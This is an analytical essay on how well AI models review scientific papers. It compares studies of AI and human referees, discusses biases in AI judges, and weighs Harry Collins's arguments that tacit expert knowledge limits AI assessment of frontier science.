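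AI reviewers can also know a good deal about a subfield. A chemistry paper claimed that its method controls the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms when modifying complex drugs. GPT-5.2's review pointed out that the paper didn't report the proportions of the different arrangements in the products, which a reader would need to judge that claim. The specialist agreed that this mattered for one of the compounds and noted that no human referee had raised it. Textbooks explain why chemists report those proportions. Few texts explain what physicists at CERN can leave out of a paper, which may be why a model can misjudge that custom even when it gets the chemistry right.

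Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and AI reviews in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal* in 2026 and concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. The CERN and ecology cases support the point about context. But specialists rated the AI's correct criticisms as more significant than those of the best human referee, which is hard to reconcile with a general lack of insight.

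### Adding an AI to a panel

Replacing one of three referees with an AI would only slightly reduce the variety of criticisms. An AI and a human raise similar points in 5.1% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two humans, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Replacing all three would make the criticisms much more repetitive and leave nobody to point out when a demand is unreasonable for the field.

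Fichtl and colleagues suggest that reviewers write their own assessment before reading an AI's, so that it doesn't influence theirs. But in May 2026, 28 of the 48 leading medical journals they surveyed prohibited reviewers from using AI, as did 13 of 63 conferences on AI and related subjects.

### Testing newer models with PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for each new model would be impractical, so the researchers built PeerReview Bench, an automatic test based on 78 of the papers. An AI judge replaces the specialists in rating a model's criticisms. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that the judge considers fully positive. Recall is the share of the referees' fully positive criticisms that the model also raises.

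With a limit of five criticisms, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 26.6%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 71.5% and 39.0%. The limit partly explains the low recall. When the researchers allowed GPT-5.4 up to 15 criticisms, it made 7.4 on average, and its recall rose to 42.3% with no loss of precision. A recall of 100% would also be an unreasonable target, since the model would have to reproduce every good point made by several referees who mostly disagree about what to criticise.

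The precision scores are probably too high. GPT-5.2 scored 88.9% on the benchmark, although specialists had rated only 60.0% of its criticisms as fully positive. The figures were 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark omits four papers and may use newly written reviews, but neither seems likely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap.

In an earlier check, AI judges agreed with specialists on individual ratings about as often as the specialists agreed with one another. The judge evidently still overrated some models much more than others. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by about 10 points in the specialists' ratings but by more than 35 in the judge's, so a newer model's high precision may reflect the judge's bias more than what a specialist would find useful.

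## Why do some studies prefer the AI review and others the human one?

Rating criticisms one at a time doesn't show which whole review an author or editor would prefer. Studies that asked this directly got conflicting answers. King and Worthington found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts in nearly every comparison. But when Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi asked life scientists to rate AI and human reviews of their own papers, the scientists mostly rated the human reviews higher (*How do authors want to use AI for review?*, 2026).

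Some other studies favour the AI review, and others the human one. In *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), two experienced editors scored reviews of cardiology manuscripts and gave the AI reviews higher scores. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Leblanc and Picek, 2026) surveyed authors at two computer science venues, most of whom trusted the AI review less than the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports the largest survey, in which participants in the AAAI conference preferred AI reviews on most criteria.

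| Study | Judges | Knew which review was AI | AI review compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | No | One paid expert's review | AI preferred |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Two editors | No | Single referees' reports | AI preferred |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* | Authors and committee members | Yes | Single conference reviews | AI preferred on six of nine criteria |
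| Leblanc and Picek | Authors | Yes | All of the paper's human reviews | AI useful but less trusted |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Authors | Yes | Usually three referees' reports together | Humans mostly preferred |

The AI did best when compared with single human reviews and worst when compared with all of a paper's human reviews together. Knowing which review came from the AI may also have affected people's judgements, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the AAAI authors knew and favoured the AI review more strongly than the committee members did.

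### The Harvard experiment

King and Worthington took their manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service run by the Harvard institute that King directs. It pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole anonymised manuscript and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The experiment covered all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews.

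Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and in the other it had a prompt written for an AI and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews, ranking each pair overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, and scoring every review from 0 to 10.

A judge may favour whichever review it reads first, so in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. A judge choosing at random would have given the AI a win in a quarter of the pairs.

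The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten randomly chosen pairs. They didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI, and they chose the AI's in 26 of 30 judgements, as Turner reports. Winning a pair took two votes and the human reviews received only four in total, so the AI won at least eight of the ten pairs. Ten pairs is a very small sample, so if the AI won exactly eight, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from 44% to 97%.

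Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, argues that a win rate near 100% should raise suspicion, because research rarely produces such clear results. But a win rate measures how consistently a judge prefers one side, which can be very high even if the two sides are close. Let d be the AI's average advantage in the judge's eyes and s the standard deviation of that advantage from pair to pair. If the advantage follows a bell curve,

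share of pairs won = Φ(d / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average advantage of half a point on a ten-point scale wins 99% of pairs if s is 0.2, but only 60% if s is 2. GPT-5.5's near-perfect record is therefore compatible with a modest difference in quality that the judge saw every time.

### Editors at medical journals

Zancanaro and colleagues compared 77 referees' reports with 41 reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The referees' reports came from the first round of review for 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in a single format, removing the headings and lists that often identify text as AI-written. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including focus, balance and precision.

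The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. The paper's table shows that the AI was significantly better on six criteria, although only five are counted in the text, which leaves out comprehension of the manuscript. If the totals followed bell curves, a randomly chosen AI review would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because many AI reviews scored close to the maximum, but it is not far from the 87% of judgements that favoured the AI in the Harvard experiment.

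The human reviews also varied much more than the AI reviews. A human review one standard deviation above the human average would have scored 13.4, slightly more than the average AI review. An editor who can get good referees may therefore gain little from an AI, but one who often gets poor reports could gain a lot.

The AI's reviews were rated higher, but its recommendations did not match the journal's decisions more often. The AI matched the decision on 27 of 40 papers (67.5%), while the majority of the human referees matched it on 23 of the 32 papers where they weren't tied (71.9%). Zancanaro and colleagues call the AI non-inferior on this measure, but they don't describe a non-inferiority margin, and with samples of this size the AI could be anywhere from about 26 points worse to 17 points better. The human referees had an advantage because the journal had their reports when it decided.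 The AI may have had one too, because it worked in a mode that searches the web, all 40 articles were eventually published, and the study describes no step to stop it from finding them.

An early comparison at the *BMJ* also favours AI. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report how one experienced editor rated 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions. On a five-point scale, the AI reviews averaged 4.1 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.7 for the human reviews. The gap was wider for comments on writing, tables and figures (3.7 against 1.8). The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so an editor can prefer AI reviews even when they don't come from a recent model. Five submissions are too few to conclude much more.

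Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok found the opposite in 119 articles from *BMJ Open*. Their human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, as King and Worthington acknowledge. But the studies used different measures. An editor can rate a clear, balanced review highly even if several referees together would raise a wider range of points.

### Do AI judges prefer AI writing?

Most of the evidence from the Harvard experiment depends on GPT-5.5's judgement. King and Worthington themselves cite research showing that language models can prefer text by other models, and that overall quality scores can be too high for AI reviews that are fluent but generic. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to the study on similar grounds, arguing that AI models think alike. The objection also applies to many of the roughly 20 studies of AI reviewing that Li examined,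 because they too used an AI judge.

King and Worthington answer several versions of this objection. The AI reviewer and the judge came from different companies. The AI kept its advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in its style and when they compared only reviews of similar length. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

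GPT-5.5 had made its overall rankings from the reviews alone, so it could have rewarded a review for sounding confident. The researchers later gave it the full manuscript as a check. Dolan reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and that it never preferred the human review in both orders of presentation.

Wording, length and order therefore can't explain the result. The checks are less useful for finding out whether the two models have the same idea of what a good review contains. Suppose a referee spends a page explaining why a survey question can't measure what the authors claim it measures, and an AI lists that problem briefly among nine smaller ones. A judge that values coverage will prefer the AI's list, even after someone rewrites the referee's page in the AI's style. Using a judge from another company helps only partly. AI reviewers from different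 companies often made the same criticisms of the *Nature*-family papers, so GPT-5.5 may have favoured Claude's criticisms because it would have made many of them itself.

The three former editors don't have this problem, but Li points out that they had not read the manuscripts as closely as an author or a dedicated referee would. Erz reports that other critics doubt the editors were experts in the papers' subjects. Such an editor can tell a specific, well-organised review from a vague one but may miss that a review's main criticism is mistaken. The cardiology study may have the same weakness, since Zancanaro and colleagues say they gave their editors the reviews but don't mention the manuscripts.

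Erz also objects that a language model produced the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews. Dolan describes them as rapidPeer's own seven areas and says the model chose only which of them applied to each manuscript. That would be a much smaller role, and it seems unlikely to have produced such a lopsided result.

### Authors as judges

Authors know their papers better than any editor does, so they are well placed to recognise a misreading. But they also have a stake in the review. An author may dislike a correct criticism because addressing it would take a lot of work, and Li accepts that authors might choose the review that gives them less to do.

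The AAAI pilot covered all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then criticised and revised its draft review. The process took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

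Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the difference between the average ratings of AI and human reviews, with a minus sign where the AI did worse.

| Criterion | AI's advantage |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
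| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

The AI also led on one other criterion. Respondents thus thought the AI reviews found more errors than the human ones but also made more. In the 320 usable written comments, the most frequent complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Nitpicking and excessive length were also common. Of the committee members who answered, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch.

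Committee members filled in most of the questionnaires about AI reviews (71%), while authors filled in most of those about human reviews (65%). If authors are harsher than committee members about any review of their work, this difference would make the AI look better than it was. It probably doesn't explain the whole preference, because the AI's lead was larger among authors alone. But authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers, and those who answered may not be typical.

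The human reviews at AAAI may also have been weaker than elsewhere. The conference needed more than 28,000 committee members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* acknowledges that such growth can bring in less experienced reviewers. Weak human reviews can't explain the Harvard result, because the human reviewers there were unusually good.

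Lemberger and colleagues set the AI a harder task. They contacted 408 life scientists whose manuscripts had gone through Review Commons, a service that reviews preprints without deciding whether to publish them. Of these, 109 rated the AI and human reviews on seven features. The human reviews scored higher on five, including insight and the use of evidence, and about the same as the AI reviews on clarity and politeness.

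Each author compared one AI review with the combined reports of typically three people. Suppose each referee finds 30% of a paper's important problems, independently of the others. Together, the three would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An AI that found half of the problems would be more thorough than any one referee but would still look less thorough than the three combined. The survey therefore shows that these authors valued a full panel's reports more than the AI's, but not whether they would have preferred the AI's review to a single referee's.

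The AI review was also an unfamiliar kind of document. The system, qed, broke each paper into a tree of claims and marked gaps in the support for each one. Authors saw its output after receiving their human reviews, so a problem a referee had already raised may no longer have seemed insightful. The survey used version 1.0 of qed, which its makers have since improved. Two of the study's three authors founded qed and the third manages Review Commons, so they had interests on both sides of the comparison.

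Of the 56 authors who answered Leblanc and Picek's survey, 83.9% found the AI review useful, and 82.1% used some of its feedback in the final version of their paper. About 57% trusted it less than the human reviews, but only about 45% rated it less useful. An author can check a suggestion and adopt it without trusting the reviewer that made it.

Their main complaint was that the AI applied the wrong standards. One of the venues, LifeCLEF, publishes short papers about competition entries, but ChatGPT's reviews called for the novelty and extra experiments expected of an ordinary research article. At the other, a regional workshop on computer vision, human reviewers gave one paper two accepts and a weak accept, while ChatGPT's average rating was a weak reject. The instructions were partly responsible, because the workshop prompt referred to the standards of top conferences and the LifeCLEF researchers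 had told ChatGPT to "Act more like a Reviewer 2", academic slang for a needlessly harsh referee.

### When authors have to answer every point

In all of these studies, authors could ignore the AI without much consequence. rapidPeer offers advice before submission. The AAAI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and Li notes that authors didn't have to answer them point by point. The life scientists received their AI reviews after the human review was over, and the two computer science venues did not use the AI reviews in their decisions.

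At many journals, an author must reply to every comment. Suppose an AI review makes 30 points, six of them important, and each takes an hour to address. An author who could address only the important ones would finish in six hours, but having to answer them all adds 24 hours of work on points that hardly matter, and may mean running an unnecessary experiment. Li describes an AI producing more than 30 bullet points on a paper Li was reviewing, and thinks authors would rate AI reviews lower if they had to answer every point.

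This is a good reason not to apply the AAAI ratings to journals. Complaints about nitpicking would presumably be more common if every minor point required a reply. But Li goes further and concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't think AI reviews are better. That conclusion fits the life-science survey but is hard to reconcile with the AAAI results, where both groups rated the AI higher for finding errors and suggesting improvements.

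Li also observes that no study has measured how AI reviews affect a normal cycle of review and revision. rapidPeer's reviews are meant to improve papers, but King and Worthington say they did not measure how much the papers improved. An experiment could measure this by giving some authors the AI review and others the human one, requiring both groups to respond in full, and asking specialists to compare the revised papers without knowing which review each paper had received.

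### Why the error rates disagree

In the Harvard study, AI reviews made incorrect claims at a third of the human rate. This seems to contradict the study of *Nature*-family papers, in which specialists judged 16.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's criticisms incorrect, compared with 7.7% of those by each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The studies differed in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

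| | King and Worthington | Study of *Nature*-family papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Human reviewers | All the paid experts | The top-rated journal referee for each paper |
| How the researchers identified mistakes | Checked claims against the manuscript | Asked specialists to judge each criticism |
| Field | Faculty drafts, mostly quantitative according to critics | Physical, biological and health sciences |
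| Length of AI review | No limit of five criticisms | At most five criticisms |

Choosing the best referee for each paper explains only part of the gap. Even compared with the lowest-rated referees, Claude Opus 4.5 had an error rate about four-fifths of theirs, well above a third. The newer model, Opus 4.8, may also have made fewer mistakes. It ran at its highest reasoning setting, and King and Worthington had expected a closer result based on research on earlier models.

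How a study checks the reviews could matter more than either. Comparing a review with the manuscript will show if the reviewer got the sample size wrong or complained that a robustness test was missing when it is in the paper. It is less likely to reveal a demand that makes no sense in the field, such as GPT-5.2's request for material that physicists at CERN don't normally publish. An AI could therefore misread papers less often than human experts do and still make more mistakes about what a field requires.

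The choice of field could have a similar effect, since a model is probably more likely to have learned the standards for a regression or a survey than the customs of a particular laboratory science. Erz reports that the Harvard sample was almost entirely quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a range that includes purely qualitative studies.

Specialists could test these explanations by rating each criticism in the Opus 4.8 and human reviews of the rapidPeer manuscripts. If the AI's lower error rate disappeared, the method of checking would be the most likely cause of the conflict. If it remained, the newer model or the choice of field would be a better explanation.

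## What do specialists know that is not written down, and does it matter here?

When GPT-5.2 asked physicists at CERN for material that their field doesn't normally publish, it lacked knowledge that the physicists take for granted and rarely have a reason to write down. This is usually called tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". If specialists rely on such knowledge to judge research, and language models learn from what people have written, AI assessments may be unable to match some expert judgements, however capable the model.

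### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into writing but hasn't been, perhaps because nobody realised it mattered. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. A cyclist can balance, for example, without being able to give a beginner instructions that work. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and includes a sense of which ideas in a field are still worth discussing. It changes as the group changes, so people lose it if they stop mixing with the others.

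Collins's best-known example of the relational kind is the TEA laser, a gas laser driven by pulses of high voltage. Collins and Thorne (2026) report in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that many of the scientists who first tried to build one from circuit diagrams failed. The design included a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, which they naturally put on the bench. This made the lead from the capacitor to the laser's top electrode too long. The laser did not work because a long lead has a high inductance, so it slows sudden changes in current.

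Groups with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. Visitors who spent time with these groups copied the arrangement, and could do so without understanding why it mattered. The circuit diagrams were correct but didn't show how long the lead should be.

Suppose one of the unsuccessful builders had submitted a paper arguing that the design could not work. A referee from a laboratory with a working laser might have asked where the capacitor was. A referee who knew only the diagrams would have been less likely to ask, but might have worked out that the lead was a problem if they knew enough about fast circuits.

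Scientists later explained the problem in terms of inductance, and the knowledge stopped being tacit. Collins and Thorne point out that tacit knowledge doesn't run out this way, because scientists keep trying new things, which produces new unwritten knowledge.

### Why physicists ignored a paper

Collective tacit knowledge is the most important kind for judging research, and *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014) shows physicists using it. In late 2010 a university physicist, whom Collins calls John Clapham, sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. It argued that LIGO, an American observatory built to detect gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime), could never succeed because its laser beams travel through a vacuum. If Clapham was right, a billion-dollar international programme had been bound to fail from the start.

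Collins emailed the paper to twelve physicists in the field and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, although one remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." Only one said he could reject it on purely technical grounds, because his own earlier calculations contradicted it. Collins used the replies and his knowledge of the field to list eight reasons for ignoring the paper. The second column of the table lists what a language model might use instead of a physicist's experience.

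| Reason for ignoring the paper | Written evidence a model could use |
|---|---|
| Training directs physicists' attention elsewhere | The journals and assumptions that papers in the field rely on |
| Tacit aspects of style | Differences from the way physicists usually write |
| Never heard of the journal | The journal's website and how often others cite it |
| Never heard of the author | The author's publication list |
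| Never come across this paper or similar ones by the author | The author's earlier preprints and who cites them |
| Author has little record of accomplishment | Where the author has published |
| Author and journal mostly cite a small circle | The reference lists |
| Attacks on relativity are long out of date | Published tests of relativity |

In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, an earlier version of the study, Collins concludes that an outsider could use hardly any of these reasons. Readers who haven't heard of a journal can't conclude anything from that unless they know which journals a physicist ought to have heard of. Collins himself could use only the last reason, despite decades of contact with the field. An experienced physicist from another field searched for the author online and saw "no obvious red flags".

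A language model is an unusual outsider, because it has read far more than any person. Clapham had posted more than 50 papers on arXiv, the server where most physicists share their preprints, and the latest 40 were in its "general physics" section. Nothing on arXiv's website marks this section as inferior, but physicists have written about its reputation on blogs and forums. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) quotes a physicist who describes it as for "papers that no serious physicist would read". A model that learned from such pages could interpret Clapham's record better than the physicist who searched for him.

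Even style leaves a measurable trace. One of arXiv's automatic filters ignores technical terms and looks only at how often an author uses the commonest words in the language. Reyes-Galindo reports that this is enough to separate physics papers from computer science papers, and to pick out many papers by people with no training in either. The citation pattern is easy to count, although it is hard to say how much self-citation is too much. (Collins admits that his own paper cites him about as often as Clapham's cites Clapham.)

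Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, report that arXiv's filters would have flagged Clapham's paper. Over one year, the filters also flagged 88% of the physics submissions that moderators rejected, excluding those the software couldn't process. This figure doesn't show how many good papers the filters flagged. It may also overstate how often the filters and moderators would agree independently, because moderators see some of the software's results before they decide.

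The filters did much worse on a harder test. Collins and Reyes-Galindo chose four technically competent papers that they believed specialists no longer took seriously, and the filters marked none of them as fringe work. One was a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, the founder of the field, that claimed a link between gamma-ray bursts and signals from his gravitational-wave detectors. The discovery would have deserved a Nobel Prize if real. But most of Weber's colleagues had stopped believing his detections around 1975, and when Collins asked in the late 1990s, he couldn't find anyone who had read the paper.

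Four hand-picked papers can't show how common such cases are, and one paper's low reputation rests on a single referee's opinion. The filters only count words, whereas a language model can follow an argument. Still, Weber's paper shows what kind of case would be difficult for a model. Today a model can learn from Collins's books that physicists ignored the paper, but in 1996 they had expressed their low opinion of it mainly in conversation, or by not bothering to read it.

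Whether an assessment should use all eight reasons is also debatable. Several concern the author or the journal, and some conferences hide authors' names from reviewers to keep such information out of the decision. The physicists were deciding how to spend their time, and one had about 800 unread papers in a folder, so reputation was a sensible shortcut. It worked in this case, since LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015 with its beams in a vacuum. But an editor who has already received a paper needs to know whether it is right, and a model that ignored the author's reputation might be fairer to an unknown author with a good idea.

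### Collins and Thorne's argument

Collins and Thorne use the Clapham study to argue that language models will always lag behind experts on new science. Their main argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. At the frontier of a science, experts have to decide which new claims to take seriously before there is a settled literature about them.
2. They rely on tacit knowledge to do this, and acquire it mostly through conversation in small, closed groups.
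3. Language models learn from written text and take no part in these conversations.
4. The experts' agreement appears in writing only later, as they settle the question.

Conclusion: language models can match experts on settled science, but not at the frontier.

The conclusion follows only if a model has no other way to reach the experts' judgement, and sometimes it might have one. It might find the flaw in a new claim by working through the physics, just as a good engineer could have worked out the problem with the TEA laser. Or it might infer the experts' opinion from public evidence, such as Clapham's record on arXiv.

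Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the statistics of written text, but object that such statistics would count against every new idea, because all new ideas are rare at first. This is a good objection to a filter that rejects whatever looks unusual. It has less force against a model that examines the reasons for a claim, which most of the physicists did not do with Clapham's paper.

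The third premise may not stay true either. Models can now process speech, and a research group could let one listen to its meetings. Collins and Thorne think this could work in principle, but only if the model had the equivalent of a general training in physics before it joined the specialists. They also warn that feeding a model large amounts of speech would be dangerous without the boundaries that scientific groups use to decide whom to listen to.

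They also argue, more surprisingly, that models can suddenly become better at a type of problem without becoming better at reasoning, because people have written more about it or developers have corrected the answers. They accept that better design and training can also improve performance.

Collins and Thorne's evidence is a series of variations on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne suppose that those versions had learned from online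 discussion of Fraser's example.

A new version of the Monty Hall problem, tried in April 2025, was set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. All 20 models tested recommended switching doors, and none considered that the contestant might want the goat. All ten people whose answers were counted did consider it.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison was uneven. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human participants, which may have prompted them to look for what had changed. They also excluded four of the 14 human replies, two of them for giving an answer without an explanation. ChatGPT did solve another version that Collins made up, in which the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes. That is hard to explain if models can solve only problems that people have already discussed, and Collins and Thorne admit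 that they don't know how it did so.

They predict that models will soon solve the apocalypse version because their paper has made it public. But models that had become better at reasoning would solve it too, so a correct answer wouldn't show which explanation was right. A better test would give older and newer models a puzzle that nobody has published.

### Questions about physics

Tests on physics itself seem at first to directly support the main argument. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), two physicists marked ChatGPT-5.1's answers to 11 basic questions. Five were about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, and six were about gravitational waves. Most of the marks were between 6 and 10 out of 10.

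The two physicists gave average marks of 7.0 and 8.6 for the five answers on the fine-structure constant. Their marks differed most on the question of whether a deeper law of physics can explain the constant. The expert answer was "we don't know yet". ChatGPT answered that nobody has explained it yet but that it probably follows from a deeper theory. One physicist gave this answer a 6 and the other gave it a 10. Their marks differed by only one point on each of the other four questions.

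The models did much worse on a question with a false premise. Collins and colleagues told a panel of models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two of the models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that a system containing such a heavy black hole produces waves of too low a frequency for LIGO to detect.

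This failure looks like a lack of expertise, but the missing knowledge isn't tacit. A standard formula gives the approximate frequency that the waves reach before the smaller object plunges into a black hole that isn't spinning:

f = c³ / (6√6 × π × G × M)

Here c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant and M is the total mass. The formula gives about 4,400 cycles per second divided by the mass in solar masses, or 4.4 cycles per second for 1,010 solar masses. LIGO detects almost nothing below about 10 cycles per second. Both the formula and LIGO's range are in the published literature, so the models failed to apply written knowledge, as did the AI systems in the superconductivity study when they overlooked relevant papers in their own collection.

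The wording of the request probably contributed. It presented the detection as a fact and asked for an article, so a model had to question its instructions to answer well. A referee's job is to question what a paper claims, and a model told to check whether LIGO could have made the detection might have done better. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge that devising the question took considerable expertise.

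Another of their questions is a better example of unwritten knowledge. They asked a panel of models whether detectors like LIGO could pick up a "breathing" wave, which expands and contracts space equally in all directions at right angles to its path. Some of the models made bizarre suggestions that ignored basic facts about working with these detectors. For example, the detectors have arms several kilometres long and can't be turned to face a source, and nobody knows in advance when a wave will arrive or from where. These facts aren't secret, but people who work with the detectors seldom need to state them.

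### Learning a field by talking

Collins's own experience is evidence against the claim that nobody can really understand a science without doing it, which is a common argument against AI judgement. He acquired what he calls interactional expertise, a command of a specialty's language and judgements that comes from talking with its members rather than doing the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) propose the bold hypothesis that someone who has spent enough time talking with practitioners could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They also argue that peer review depends on interactional expertise, since reviewers often have to judge work they couldn't do themselves.

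Collins tested this on himself in the mid-2000s. A physicist wrote seven technical questions about gravitational waves, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then tried to tell which set of answers came from Collins. Seven couldn't, and the other two chose the wrong person. The test was limited because it excluded mathematics and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

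In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) reports a larger test with eight new questions. The markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without being told who had written it, so the maximum total was 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
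| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins came close to the specialists even though he couldn't do a calculation in their field. The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the specialists but did little better than the social scientists. The one who did best had learned about the subject from seminars, popular articles and papers read while serving on review and policy committees. Someone with enough standing to review work in a neighbouring field may therefore know much less about it than a specialist.

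The last column shows that the two social scientists gave everyone similar marks, because they couldn't tell a specialist's answer from an outsider's. An editor from another field faces the same difficulty.

If Collins could learn to talk like a specialist without building a detector or analysing its data, a language model's lack of a body and a laboratory need not stop it from doing the same. But Collins learned through years of conversation, so his success doesn't show that reading would have been enough. The astronomers had read only a little of the literature, whereas a model may have read most of it, so their low marks don't show that reading is not enough.

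One of Collins's mistakes suggests that reading can sometimes be better. When asked why a future detector should be underground, he said the main benefit was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, and he was sure that the physicists had it wrong. Experts had believed this ten years earlier, but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. Collins had missed the change because he was attending fewer meetings. It was already in a 2011 review article, so a model that had read the recent literature could have got this right.

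More than this, Collins missed knowing how seriously to take what particular people said. When the first signs of a real gravitational wave appeared in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He estimates that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. A physicist who calls an argument "very weird" may mean something different depending on who made it. Very little of this is likely to appear in published papers, so a model that reads only the literature would mostly lack it.

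### Inferring rules from decisions

Experts' decisions may reveal knowledge that they can't explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could work out experts' unspoken rules from their decisions. The experts were mathematics tutors, not scientists. GPT-4o read 320 short conversations in which a child made a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply, then listed the steps that experts seemed to follow.

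Cho and colleagues gave this list to one group of people who had never taught mathematics. Another group received a three-step guide based on earlier interviews with four expert tutors, and a third received no guide. Everyone then replied to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, the group without a guide scored 0.84 points lower than the experts, and the group with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 points lower. The novices with GPT-4o's list scored 0.09 points higher than the experts, which was not a significant difference.

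The improvement over the interview-based guide was clear only in how caring the replies were, and the two groups' replies did not differ significantly in how useful they were to the student. GPT-4o also scored the replies, so it may have favoured the qualities its own list emphasised, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check.

GPT-4o's list contained ordinary advice, such as acknowledging the student's effort and finishing with encouragement. The guide from the interviews also included encouragement, but only as one of many options. So the experts could say that encouragement mattered, but the interviews hadn't shown how consistently they used it.

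Even so, the method could be useful in science, because referees and editors leave a large written record of their decisions. A model given thousands of referees' reports on particle physics papers might infer that the field doesn't require the full statistical model, because referees almost never ask for it. No physicist would have to think of mentioning the rule. The method would work best for stable customs that affect many decisions, and would help less with a new controversy, because there would be few decisions to learn from.

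### New results and "hypernormal" science

The strongest evidence against Collins and Thorne's account is research in which a model produced something that nobody had written. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the result.

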